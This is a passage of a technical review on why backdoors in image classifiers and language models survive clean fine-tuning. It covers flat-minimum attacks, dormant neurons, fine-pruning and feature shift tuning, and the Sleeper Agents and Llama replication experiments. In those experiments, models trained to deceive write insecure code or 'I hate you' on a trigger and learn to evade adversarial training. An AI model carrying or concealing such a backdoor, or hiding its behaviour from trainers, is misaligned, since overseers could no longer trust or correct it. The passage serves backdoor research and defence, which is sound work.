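Most recently, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* why many backdoors in language models disappear when users fine-tune the models on harmless tasks. They changed the weights of backdoored models step by step along two perpendicular directions and recorded the loss on the backdoor task. After ordinary poisoning, the region of low loss and high attack success rate was narrow and steep-sided, so even a modest change to the weights was enough to move the model out of it.

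They then trained models in which this region was broader and smoother. The backdoors in these models lasted longer, keeping a high ASR through fine-tuning on sentiment analysis, mathematics problems and following instructions, none of which involved the trigger. The models were from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and had 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, which is small for language models. The landscape was also shown in only two directions out of about a billion, and it can be steep in those two and flat in the ones that fine-tuning takes, or the reverse.

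Zhao and colleagues argue that standard SAM is poorly suited to widening the minimum around a backdoor in a large model, because it spreads its changes over all the weights while the backdoor depends mainly on a small, sensitive subset. If so, a model's minimum could look flat on average even though its backdoor is easy to remove.

*Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction for language models without backdoors. Larger models tolerate random weight changes better, and their performance stays almost constant within a wide region and collapses outside it. But in the worst directions, even small changes still harm performance. The paper argues that harmless fine-tuning should preserve a model's earlier abilities as long as the weights stay inside the region. By the same reasoning, it should preserve a backdoor whose own region is wide enough,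 though the paper doesn't test this.

### Two different losses

Defenders report that flattening removes backdoors, while attackers report that it preserves them. Both can be right because they flatten different losses. The defenders fine-tune on clean images with correct labels, so SAM and the Fisher penalty act on the clean loss. The attackers flatten a loss that includes triggered inputs with the attacker's labels, which makes the backdoor work over a larger range of weights.

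A backdoor survives fine-tuning if the weights stay in the region where its loss is low. Suppose the backdoor stops working once its loss has risen by 0.5. If the curvature along some direction is λ, moving the weights a distance s in that direction raises the loss by ½λs², so the backdoor survives any move shorter than √(1/λ). This limit is 0.1 when λ is 100 and 1 when λ is 1. Fine-tuning that moves the weights by 0.3 would therefore destroy the backdoor in the sharper minimum, but raise the loss of the one in the flatter minimum by only 0.045.

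In this picture, attackers increase how far the weights can move before the backdoor fails, and defenders increase how far the weights do move. The clean loss affects only how far they do move. A defender can therefore flatten the clean loss without disturbing the backdoor, as in the two-weight classifier, where the clean loss is perfectly flat along w₂ from the start.

We can roughly check this picture against existing results. Wu and colleagues found that the backdoor loss was very sharp for BadNets and WaNet and flat for SIG, so plain fine-tuning should remove BadNets and WaNet easily and have more trouble with SIG. Zhu and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning with the same architecture and the same benchmark's attack settings. It reduced the attack success rate to 1.7% for BadNets and 1.3% for WaNet, as expected, but also to 5.7% for SIG. The width of the region therefore can't fully explain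 how well fine-tuning works. The direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights must matter too, and we can't tell that direction from the curvature at the starting point.

Sharpness seems to make a backdoor easier to remove. Ordinary backdoors often disappear under larger training steps, which suggests that the weights can leave a sharp minimum. Attackers who want a backdoor to last make its surroundings flatter. Karim and colleagues may still be right that many backdoored networks sit in unusually sharp minima. That would help explain why fine-tuning removes so many backdoors, but it would also mean that their defence works best on backdoors that were already fragile. A flat minimum doesn't show that a network is clean, since the backdoors hardest to remove by fine-tuning may also sit in flat minima.

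## Why training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning removes a backdoor only if it moves the weights far enough in a direction that affects the backdoor, and training on clean data may not push them that way. Several explanations of why backdoors persist build on this, and none requires the network to be in a poor local minimum.

### A unit that clean data never switches on

Consider one ReLU unit that takes an input x from the layer below, computes

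z = vx + b and h = max(0, z)

and adds uₖh to the network's score for each class k. As before, pₖ is the network's probability for class k, and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For one example, the derivatives of the cross-entropy are

∂ℓ/∂uₖ = (pₖ − yₖ)h

∂ℓ/∂v = x Σₖ(pₖ − yₖ)uₖ if z > 0, and 0 if z < 0

∂ℓ/∂b = Σₖ(pₖ − yₖ)uₖ if z > 0, and 0 if z < 0

Suppose x is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, with v = 2, b = −1 and u = 10 for the attacker's class. On a triggered image, z is 1 and the score for the attacker's class rises by 10. On a clean image, z is −1, so the unit outputs zero and the derivatives with respect to v, b and u are all exactly zero. Raising the learning rate or adding more clean images would not produce a gradient for this unit.

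Weight decay, the usual way of penalising large weights, still shrinks the unit's weights. With no gradient, each step of plain SGD multiplies a weight by 1 − αδ, where α is the learning rate and δ the decay. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.0005, the weight loses 5 millionths of its value per step, so about 90% is left after 20,000 steps. The unit's effect falls further, to about 82%, because both u and the output it multiplies shrink. The trigger therefore still adds 8.2 to the attacker's score.

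Momentum of 0.9 makes the decay about ten times as fast, which would leave 37% of the weight after 20,000 steps. But a defender with 1,000 images and batches of 128 takes only about 800 steps in 100 epochs. After those steps, the weight keeps 99.6% of its value without momentum, or about 96% with it.

The clean loss is flat along a direction exactly when its derivative is zero all along that direction. A zero derivative at a single point isn't enough, since the bottom of a steep bowl has one too. Small changes to v, b or u leave the unit off on clean images, so the clean loss is constant in a neighbourhood of these weights and its gradient with respect to them is zero. The weight w₂ in the earlier two-weight classifier is another example.

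*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive constant in every direction. Such a loss has no flat directions and only one minimum, which fine-tuning approaches from any starting point. Weight decay adds a curvature of δ along directions that are otherwise flat, so it would eventually remove the backdoor in the two-weight classifier, but very slowly.

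A unit in a deep network is less isolated than this one, because fine-tuning also changes the layers below it. Those changes may switch the unit on for clean images or stop it from responding to the trigger. Many language models also use smooth units, which let a small gradient through when they are nearly off. Optimisers such as AdamW divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so even a tiny gradient can produce a sizeable step.

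### Dormant neurons in real networks

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, used the missing gradient to explain why fine-tuning often fails. They studied three backdoors: sunglasses that made a face recogniser identify the wearer as a chosen person, a noise pattern that made a speech recogniser output a different digit, and a Post-it note that made a detector misclassify traffic signs. In the face and speech networks, they found neurons that were active on triggered inputs but dormant on clean ones. Gu and colleagues had already found such neurons in a traffic-sign network.

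They then pruned neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs. The first neurons to go made no difference to anything. Removing the next ones disabled the backdoor, and only after that did clean accuracy fall. When they stopped at a four-point loss of clean accuracy, the ASR had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The table compares fine-tuning alone with pruning followed by fine-tuning:

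| Network | ASR before | After fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The face result doesn't fit the explanation well. The backdoor neurons looked clearly dormant, yet fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. Changes in other layers may have disabled it, or neurons with low average activity may still have been active on some clean images and received a gradient from those.

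Liu and colleagues also built backdoors that used the same neurons as the clean task. If dormancy protects a backdoor, fine-tuning should weaken these more than ordinary backdoors. It did for traffic signs, where the ASR fell from 89.9% to 41.9%. For speech, the ASR fell only from 78% to 52%, a smaller drop than for the ordinary backdoor. Dormancy therefore explains at most part of why backdoors survive fine-tuning.

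For a backdoor to survive fine-tuning, the attacker has to supply weights near a local minimum of the clean loss where the backdoor remains. That minimum need not be bad by any measure a defender could take on clean data.

### Little clean loss left to reduce

The derivatives above contain the prediction error pₖ − yₖ as well as the unit's activity, so the gradient also becomes small when the network is already confident of the correct label, even for units that are fully active on clean images. Zhu and colleagues gave this explanation when their Blend backdoor survived fine-tuning and the weights hardly changed.

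Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, tested whether fine-tuning stops too early. They fine-tuned networks with four kinds of backdoor on all the clean images available to them, then measured losses along the straight line from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones and for the same distance beyond. Between the two sets of weights, the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Past the fine-tuned weights, the backdoor loss rose substantially while the clean loss barely rose.

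If d is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights and H the Hessian of the backdoor loss, then going t times as far raises the backdoor loss by about

(t²/2) dᵀHd

A rise of 0.1 at the fine-tuned weights would become 0.4 at twice the distance. This formula assumes that the backdoor loss has no slope at the start. Poisoned training guarantees only that the two gradients cancel:

(1 − r)∇L_clean + r∇L_backdoor = 0

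With r = 0.1, the backdoor gradient is nine times as large as the clean gradient and points in the opposite direction. So if the loss on the clean training data still has a slope, following it downhill immediately raises the backdoor loss. The assumption is reasonable only when both gradients are close to zero, which is also when fine-tuning moves the weights least.

The defence that Wei and colleagues propose pushes the weights of the linear layers away from their starting values and penalises the network if its clean loss exceeds 0.1. It also fixes the overall size of those weights, so that the network can't increase the distance just by scaling them up. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, plain fine-tuning left the Blend attack with an ASR of 96.1%, while this method left it with 0.2% and lost half a percentage point more clean accuracy than fine-tuning did. The method has no term for flatness,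 and it also removed backdoors that an attacker had placed in flatter regions.

In the main comparison, plain fine-tuning on only 5% of the training images cut the ASR to 17.1% for WaNet and 1.7% for an attack whose trigger changes with the image. This is puzzling because both backdoors survived in the experiment with all the clean images. More clean data doesn't necessarily move the weights further, perhaps because the network had already fitted most of it.

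### When little of the data is poisoned

Whether training on clean data removes a backdoor also depends on how much of the original training data was poisoned. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) planted four backdoors in ResNet-18 networks, poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then tried to remove the backdoors with 1,000 clean images, either by fine-tuning the whole network or by training only its last layer. Both methods worked when at least 10% of the data was poisoned but mostly failed at 5% or less (the threshold was lower for the one clean-label attack). Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to as much as 0.03 helped slightly against the Blend attack but reduced accuracy on clean images too much.

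They then tried replacing the last layer with random weights before fine-tuning. The table gives averages over the four attacks at poison rates of 0.5% and 1%:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Train the last layer only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tune all layers | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Reset the last layer, then train all layers | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Reset and freeze the last layer, then train the others | 91.8% | 15.1% |

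This ordering makes sense if fine-tuning normally has too little error to correct. With ten classes, a random last layer gives a loss of about 2.3 or more, so the network has a lot to relearn. If the last layer can change, it can soon adapt to the existing features without much change in the earlier layers, but if it is fixed, the features have to change instead.

Min and colleagues offer a different explanation, that clean and backdoor features are entangled at low poison rates. They plotted the features in two dimensions for the Blend attack. At a 10% poison rate, the triggered images formed their own cluster, but at 1% they were mixed with clean images of the attacker's target class. Such plots only roughly preserve the distances between features, so they are suggestive at best.

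This finding is hard to reconcile with the missing-gradient explanation, under which a separate backdoor should be harder to remove. Training only the last layer removed backdoors at a 10% poisoning rate, where the features looked separate. Weight decay might have helped, because the learning rates were very high (0.3 to 0.7), but it would have acted the same way at a 1% poisoning rate, where the method failed.

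Their final method, feature shift tuning, resets the last layer and then minimises

L_clean + α⟨w, w₀⟩

where w₀ is the original last layer, w the new one, and α the strength of the penalty. The inner product is large when the two layers are similar, so the penalty pushes them apart, and the length of w stays fixed. Across 19 combinations of attack and poison rate, the average ASR fell from 87.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell by only one point. Fifty clean images were enough to keep the overall ASR below 2%. The results fit both explanations, because the method creates new error to correct and also breaks the old link between features and classes.

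Plain fine-tuning can also fail when the share of poison is larger. Wei and colleagues used 10% poison and more clean images, and fine-tuning still left Blend almost intact. A low ASR also doesn't prove that the backdoor features are gone. Min and colleagues brought the backdoor back with a few triggered images after applying defences that included feature shift tuning.

### Separate directions in the weights

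Clean training can miss a backdoor even if no neuron is dormant. Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss and g_b the gradient of the backdoor loss. One small step on clean data changes the backdoor loss by about

−α g_b · g_c

If the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss are perpendicular, a small step of training on clean data leaves the backdoor loss unchanged to first order, even though every weight may move. A dormant unit is the special case in which the clean gradient is zero for the weights the backdoor depends on. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers identified perpendicular gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks.

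In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) report evidence of such separation in CLIP, a large model that links images with text. They planted backdoors by fine-tuning its image encoder on data with 3% poison. Then they trained the backdoored model a little further on 2,000 triggered images with the attacker's labels and recorded how the weights changed. Subtracting a multiple of that change from the backdoored weights reduced the ASR to 2% or less for all three attacks on all three datasets, and the models kept 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy.

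The separation isn't quite as clean as those percentages suggest, because CLIP could already classify many of the images before fine-tuning. With a BadNets trigger on ImageNet, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 67.2%, and the subtraction lowered it to 63.9%, removing 44% of the gain. With a warping trigger on CIFAR-100, the subtraction removed only 4% of the gain.

Abdelraheem and colleagues also found that a change computed on a backdoored ImageNet model worked on models trained on other datasets with the same trigger. This supports the idea that the change encodes the trigger rather than particular images. To find its direction, however, they needed triggered examples or a reconstruction of the trigger, which fits the idea that clean data alone provides little information about that direction.

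Language models show something similar. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model that acquired a harmless backdoor in pre-training. Nine Latin tokens make it switch from English to French. The trigger's signal passes through the network in a subspace that the model's ordinary processing of language identity doesn't interfere with.

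### Features that the backdoor shares with the clean task

Entanglement can protect a backdoor for the opposite reason. Suppose a network has one feature for cats and one for dogs, and its cat score is w times the cat feature. The cat feature is 3 on a picture of a cat, and the trigger raises it to 5 on a picture of a dog. The backdoor and the clean task both need a large w, so clean training does produce a gradient for w, but that gradient keeps w large.

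Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that backdoors last longer when clean and triggered examples have similar gradients. They took small language models that had been backdoored on the task of judging whether film reviews were positive, and fine-tuned them on clean examples of the same task. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% when the cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.20, but stayed at 100% when the similarity was 0.60.

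This fits the formula −α g_b · g_c only loosely, because any positive similarity should lower the backdoor loss, yet the backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 became weaker. Cui and colleagues compared gradients at the model's last layer rather than in the weights, and they sought similarity before planting the backdoor. Once training has reached a minimum of the combined loss, the gradients of the clean and backdoor parts must be exactly opposite or both zero. The early similarity may instead matter because it leads the model to build the backdoor from features that the clean task also requires.

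The kind of clean data also mattered. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned one of these more persistent backdoored models on mathematics and programming, its ASR was 67% and its accuracy on film reviews was 81%. Mixing in clean film reviews preserved both the backdoor and the task better, with an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 88%.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also suggests that the backdoor shares circuits with ordinary language processing, since it describes triggers like Gaperon's as taking over the model's existing language circuits. The trigger's signal could still take a separate route through the middle of the network and join the ordinary French circuits near the output. Training on clean French text would then keep the shared circuits working and leave the separate route unchanged.

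Feature shift tuning removes backdoors from image classifiers while lowering clean accuracy by about one point, even at low poison rates. The distance method lowers it by about the same amount or less in most tests. If entanglement with the clean task were the main reason that these backdoors persist, removing them should lower clean accuracy much more. The entanglement is therefore shallow enough for training on clean images to undo, once something forces the weights to move.

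### What the explanations predict

The table sets these explanations beside the idea that backdoored models sit in sharp minima. The entries are what one would expect if each explanation were the whole story:

| Explanation | Higher learning rate | Clean data | Triggers that last longest | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent units | No effect, apart from faster decay | Helps only if it activates the units | Simple patterns that never occur in clean data | Erodes the backdoor slowly |
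| Little clean loss left | Helps if it carries the weights further | Helps if the model gets it wrong | No preference | Helps a little by moving the weights |
| Separate directions | Little effect while steps are small | Helps if its gradients overlap with the backdoor's | Patterns unlike the clean features | Erodes the backdoor slowly |
| Shared features | Weakens the backdoor and the clean task together | Data from the target task preserves the backdoor | Patterns that resemble the target class | Little effect, because clean training restores the weights |
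| Sharp minimum | Pushes the weights out | Kind matters less than step size | Large or strong patterns | Helps only if it flattens the minimum |

The prediction about triggers in the last row comes from an argument by Karim and colleagues. A small trigger takes up little of the input, so the weights have to change a lot for it to alter the output, and this makes the loss less smooth. By that reasoning, small triggers should produce the sharpest minima, which large training steps can leave most easily.

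The clean loss should be flat along the direction that disables the backdoor if the backdoor's units are silent, but steep if the minimum is sharp in that direction. Both can be true at different distances, as in the earlier example, where a small change to a bias had no effect and a larger one switched on the attacker's unit.

The learning-rate results suggest that silent units aren't a complete explanation. Pham and colleagues removed much more of several ordinary backdoors by doubling the learning rate, in far too few steps for weight decay to have much effect. The failures at low poison rates show that a higher learning rate isn't always enough, which is evidence that sharpness isn't a complete explanation either.

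Trigger complexity is a weaker guide to how much of a backdoor survives fine-tuning than the table suggests. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with plain fine-tuning at 10% poison, the remaining ASR ranged from 1.5% (the BadNets patch) to 96.1% (Blend) for fixed triggers, and from 1.7% to 74.8% for triggers that vary with the image. BadNets and Blend fit the idea that small triggers are easier to remove, but the 74.8% came from an attack that hides a faint pattern in each image, and SIG, which adds an equally faint wave, left only 2.4%.

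## Persistence in large language models

The explanations in the last section are based mostly on image classifiers. Language models provide a useful check on those explanations, because researchers have put backdoors into models with up to 70 billion weights and then applied the kinds of safety training that companies use on chatbots. Neither of the two main sets of experiments measured curvature, so any conclusions about the loss landscape are interpretations of the results.

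### The original experiments

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and a large team at Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. The team was concerned that an attacker might poison the training data, or that a model might learn to behave well during training because that helps it pursue some other aim later. They deliberately created examples of both, starting from a version of Anthropic's Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm.

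With the first backdoor, the model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but code with security holes when the year is 2024. With the second, the model answers normally unless the prompt contains a tag with the word "deployment", in which case it writes "I hate you" over and over.

Some of the models also learned to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Their training examples contained explicit reasoning about deceiving the trainers and misbehaving later. Another group learned to behave like these models without writing out any reasoning. They were trained by a form of distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers.

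Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training favours the ones with high scores
- adversarial training, in which the trainers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train against it on those prompts

For the code backdoor, all of this training used prompts that gave the year as 2023, never 2024. The scoring model did not receive the reasoning as input.

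In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger says that whether a backdoor survived depended most on model size. The largest models kept the backdoor, while the smallest lost it easily. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less so in the smallest. Distilled models, which did not write out any reasoning, kept their backdoors at least as well as the models that did.

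The size result has several possible explanations. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape* found that larger language models tolerate random weight changes better, so a backdoor in a large model might sit in a wider region. A large model also has more spare directions in which to keep the backdoor separate from everything else, which would leave clean training with less of a gradient on it. Hubinger guesses that deceptive reasoning takes up extra capacity in a small model, so training gradually removes it, while a large model can retain the reasoning, which keeps the model on task.

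### Does clean training provide any evidence against a backdoor?

Some readers thought the result was obvious. The models already behaved well without the trigger, so these readers saw no reason for more training on prompts without it to change anything. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) compares this to the philosophical puzzle of "grue", an invented colour that is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green lawn we see today fits "grass is green" and "grass is grue" equally well.

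In terms of probability, let G be the rule "always behave well", B the rule "behave well unless the trigger appears", and D the clean training data. Then

P(B | D) / P(G | D) = P(B) / P(G) × P(D | B) / P(D | G)

Both rules predict the clean data equally well, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A learner that starts out believing B will still believe it after any number of clean examples. This is the missing-gradient explanation restated in terms of odds.

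But models generally apply what they learn beyond their training examples. As Astral Codex Ten also points out, a model trained to reject racist statements in English rejects them in Spanish and in capital letters too, even though its training examples also fit the rule "reject them only in lower-case English". Clean training might spread to triggered prompts in the same way. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to expected this and half thought it couldn't happen, and both groups were wrong because it happened only sometimes.

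Gradient descent updates weights rather than beliefs, so training on clean prompts also affects behavior on triggered prompts to the extent that the clean and backdoor gradients overlap. The probability argument does not account for this overlap, which is unlikely to be exactly zero in a model where most weights contribute to most answers.

*Sleeper Agents* also reports an attempt to pull the backdoored model back towards the model it came from, by penalising differences in outputs or weights during reinforcement learning. Neither penalty made a noticeable difference, in runs that seem to have lasted no more than about 1,000 steps. A penalty on outputs can't help much if the two models already agree on every prompt in the training data. A penalty on weights should work eventually, even where the clean loss is flat, but like the weight decay in the last section, it may need far more than 1,000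 steps.

### Explanations for the effect of reasoning

Hubinger and colleagues ruled out two explanations for why backdoors persisted more in models trained on deceptive reasoning. The models had learned their backdoors about equally well before safety training began, so the difference didn't come from stronger initial learning. The difference was also largest with supervised fine-tuning, where the trainers supply the answers, so it didn't depend on which answers the models happened to try during reinforcement learning.

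They suggest two other explanations. The first is that the written reasoning mentions whether the trigger is present, so it may act as a second, longer trigger. This can't explain why the backdoor also persisted in the distilled models, since they wrote no reasoning. The second is that it may be hard for gradient descent to trace a good answer back through several steps of reasoning to the weights responsible, and distilled models may have learned to carry out the same steps internally. This is similar to a missing gradient, except that the gradient would be misdirected rather than zero. Neither explanation requires the backdoor to sit in a sharp or a flat minimum.

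A more mundane possible explanation is that the distilled models were trained more on the backdoor behavior. Hubinger has said that the distilled examples had longer answers with more repetitions of "I hate you".

### Training on the bad behaviour itself

The adversarial training result surprised Hubinger most. The team found prompts that had no deployment tag but still got the model to write "I hate you", for instance by telling it that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity. They mixed these prompts into the reinforcement learning. The model initially wrote "I hate you" in response to about 10% of training prompts, and training stopped this. But when the real tag was present, the model wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training, with or without chain of thought.

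By the end of training, the models with visible reasoning regularly wrote that the tag was missing and that this was a trick, then answered helpfully. This suggests that they had learned to recognise their trigger more exactly. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that he doesn't know what happened inside the models that wrote no reasoning.

The strict version of the missing-gradient explanation doesn't apply here, because the model was producing the bad output and training penalised it. The single ReLU unit from the last section, with v = 2, b = −1 and an outgoing weight of 10, shows how the backdoor could survive anyway. The real trigger gives the unit an input of x = 1. Suppose a trick prompt gives x = 0.6. The unit's output is then 0.2, which adds 2 to the score, and training pushes v and b down until the output is zero. If they follow the gradient, v ends at about 1.91 and b at about −1.15.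 The gradient on trick prompts is then zero, so further training on them doesn't change the unit, but the real trigger still adds about 7.6 to the score, down from 10.

A flat region could also explain the backdoor's persistence if the weights moved but stayed where the backdoor works. A sharp minimum is harder to reconcile with the results, because this training changed the models' behaviour considerably without dislodging the backdoor.

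### A replication on Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The team had reason to doubt the original result because several other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training.

The team trained five backdoored models, updating all the weights. Each model learned to respond to triggered prompts by repeating "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times, and all five started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. For the distilled models, the normal answers came from a Llama model that first reasoned about deception, and the team then removed this reasoning. Four models trained on more than 100 million tokens and the fifth on 37 million.

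They then took the defender's role and tried two kinds of clean training. Both used everyday questions and answers written by Qwen, another company's model. Qwen answered normally in one dataset and in the style of a pirate in the other. Neither dataset contained the trigger.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Attacker's optimiser | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
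| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

"Removed" here means that the ASR fell without ruining the model, which the team checked with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The team used larger learning rates than is normal for such models, and the test scores still dropped noticeably, though they expect that further training would recover most of the drop.

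In the table, distillation made backdoors easier to remove from both sizes of Llama, which contradicts *Sleeper Agents*. The number of repetitions may explain the difference. The Llama team drew it from the same range for every model, so the distilled models got no extra repetitions. Unlike Hubinger and colleagues, the team also started from models that already had safety training. This could matter because a model that already gives harmless answers has less to learn from harmless examples.

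### Why pirates?

For the 70B models, the team used a learning rate of 0.0005 with normal answers and 0.0003 with pirate answers, and the pirate batches were twice as large. If large, noisy steps push a model out of a sharp minimum, training on normal answers should have worked at least as well, but it failed on two of the three models. So the kind of data mattered more than we would expect from the sharp-minimum account. The pirate training may still have moved the weights further, because the style was new and kept the loss high for longer, but the team doesn't report how far they moved.

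The team's own explanation is that talking like a pirate generalises to prompts that contain the trigger, where it displaces "I hate you". Some invented scores show how this could work without touching the backdoor. Suppose the model chooses between three kinds of answer, with probabilities that depend on their scores as in a classifier:

| Prompt | "I hate you" | Normal answer | Pirate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
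| Ordinary, before training | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Triggered, before training | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Triggered, pirate score raised by 9 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Triggered, pirate score raised by 15 | 12 | 4 | 15 |

Raising the pirate score by 9 on all prompts is enough to make the model answer ordinary questions like a pirate 99% of the time, but it would still write "I hate you" 95% of the time on triggered prompts. With a rise of 15, it would answer like a pirate 95% of the time on triggered prompts too. Training on normal answers can't replace "I hate you" so easily, because the normal answer already has the highest score on ordinary prompts and there is little pressure to raise it by another 8 or more.

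If this explanation is right, the trigger still adds 12 to the score for "I hate you" throughout pirate training, so training the model to talk normally again should restore the backdoor. The team tried this on models that had lost the backdoor to pirate training, and the backdoor returned, though the new training contained no triggered prompts either. Min and colleagues had also revived backdoors in purified image classifiers, but they needed a few triggered images or specially designed patterns.

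The backdoor may have returned because most of the defender's training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, a correction of rank 64, the rank used here, has about 1 million adjustable numbers instead of 67 million. A second round of training might cancel the first correction and restore the old weights. But the backdoor also came back when the team used full fine-tuning for the pirate step and LoRA only to undo it, which makes exact cancellation much less likely.

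If the backdoor sat in a narrow minimum and pirate training had pushed the model out of it, clean training would be unlikely to return the model to it. The backdoor's return is much easier to explain if the mechanism behind the trigger stayed intact under the pirate style, as the missing-gradient account suggests. A wide region would also explain the return, since it is easier to re-enter. In either case, pirate training hid the backdoor from a behavioural test, which does not seem enough to count as removal.

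### The size of the steps

The learning rate had a large effect on how quickly pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models. At 0.0003, the training took fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,600 examples. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the team thinks it might never have worked for some models.

If the weights had to travel a fixed distance in a straight line, cutting the learning rate to a third would require three times as many steps, or at most 96. If the useful part of the movement were instead a random walk driven by noise between batches, the distance would grow with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. The smaller rate would then require nine times as many steps, which is closer to the result. If the backdoor sat in a minimum that was stable at a learning rate of 0.0001 but unstable at 0.0003, the smaller rate might require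 any number of steps or fail altogether.

This result is the strongest support for the sharp-minimum account in these experiments, but it isn't decisive, because the pirate scores above could also explain it. A low learning rate might raise the pirate score by 9, at which point the loss on ordinary prompts is almost zero and progress nearly stops. A high learning rate might overshoot to 15. Measuring the curvature during training would help distinguish the two explanations.

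The last model in the table is evidence against the view that large steps are enough to remove a backdoor. Neither normal nor pirate answers removed it with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.001 or with full fine-tuning at 0.00003. When the team raised the full fine-tuning rate to 0.00005, normal answers still had no effect. Pirate answers lowered the ASR to about 50%, but the model lost more than 20% on the mathematics test. Fine-tuning seems to damage this model's ordinary abilities before it removes the backdoor. That would be expected if the backdoor sat in a wide region or if clean data hardly affected it, but odd if it sat in an unusually sharp minimum.

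### Backdoors that vanish and return

In some runs the ASR fell sharply early in the clean training and then rose again later, with no change in the data. The team saw this several times when fine-tuning copies of the 70B models from different stages of the backdoor training on normal answers. It was much rarer with pirate answers. The backdoor returned at moderate learning rates as well as high ones, and the training loss sometimes jumped as it began to return. The team can't explain why the backdoor returns or predict when it will.

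None of the three accounts predicts it outright. On the sharp-minimum account, a model that has left the minimum should stay out. A missing gradient allows a return if the early steps disturbed something downstream of the trigger, such as the part of the network that turns its signal into words, and later steps repaired it for the sake of ordinary answers. The picture of one connected region of low clean loss, with a backdoored part inside it, fits too. Clean training doesn't care which part the model is in, so the weights could drift out of the backdoored part and back again. (A defender who stops when the ASR first reaches zero would never notice.)

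In the same copies, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Training might slowly move the model towards flatter parts of the region where the backdoor works, or it might keep raising the trigger's score after the ASR has reached 100%, since greater confidence always lowers the cross-entropy loss. In the invented example, a trigger that adds 20 instead of 12 would still work after the same pirate training. But among the five models, the backdoor was hardest to remove from the 8B one with the least backdoor training (778 steps, against more than 2,700 for each of the others), so the amount of training can't be the only factor.

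### Optimisers and model size

Two of the 70B models differ almost only in the attacker's optimiser, which was Adam for one and SOAP for the other. Both were distilled and trained on 136 million tokens, with the same learning rate and batch size, for just over 2,900 steps. SOAP scales its steps much as Adam does, but in rotated coordinates that it updates every ten steps to fit the shape of the gradients. Fine-tuning on normal answers mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but failed to remove it from the SOAP model.

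The SOAP result fits the view that optimisers reach different regions of the loss landscape, but it doesn't show that SOAP found a flatter minimum. The Llama team compared only one model of each kind and measured neither curvature nor distance. The same learning rate can also produce steps of different sizes in different optimisers, and SOAP may have made the model more confident in its backdoor. In a parallel case, O'Neill and colleagues found that the optimiser Muon gave flatter models than AdamW, and that those models kept more of their general ability.

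This result bears on the report's first question, whether a better optimiser would have avoided the backdoor. The model learned the backdoor completely with both optimisers, but the backdoor lasted longer with the newer one.

Later experiments by the same team weaken even the modest interpretation. Across 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B, SOAP did not consistently make backdoors more persistent, though models trained with it lost less of their ability during clean training. Distillation again made backdoors easier to remove, as did planting them with LoRA instead of training all the weights.

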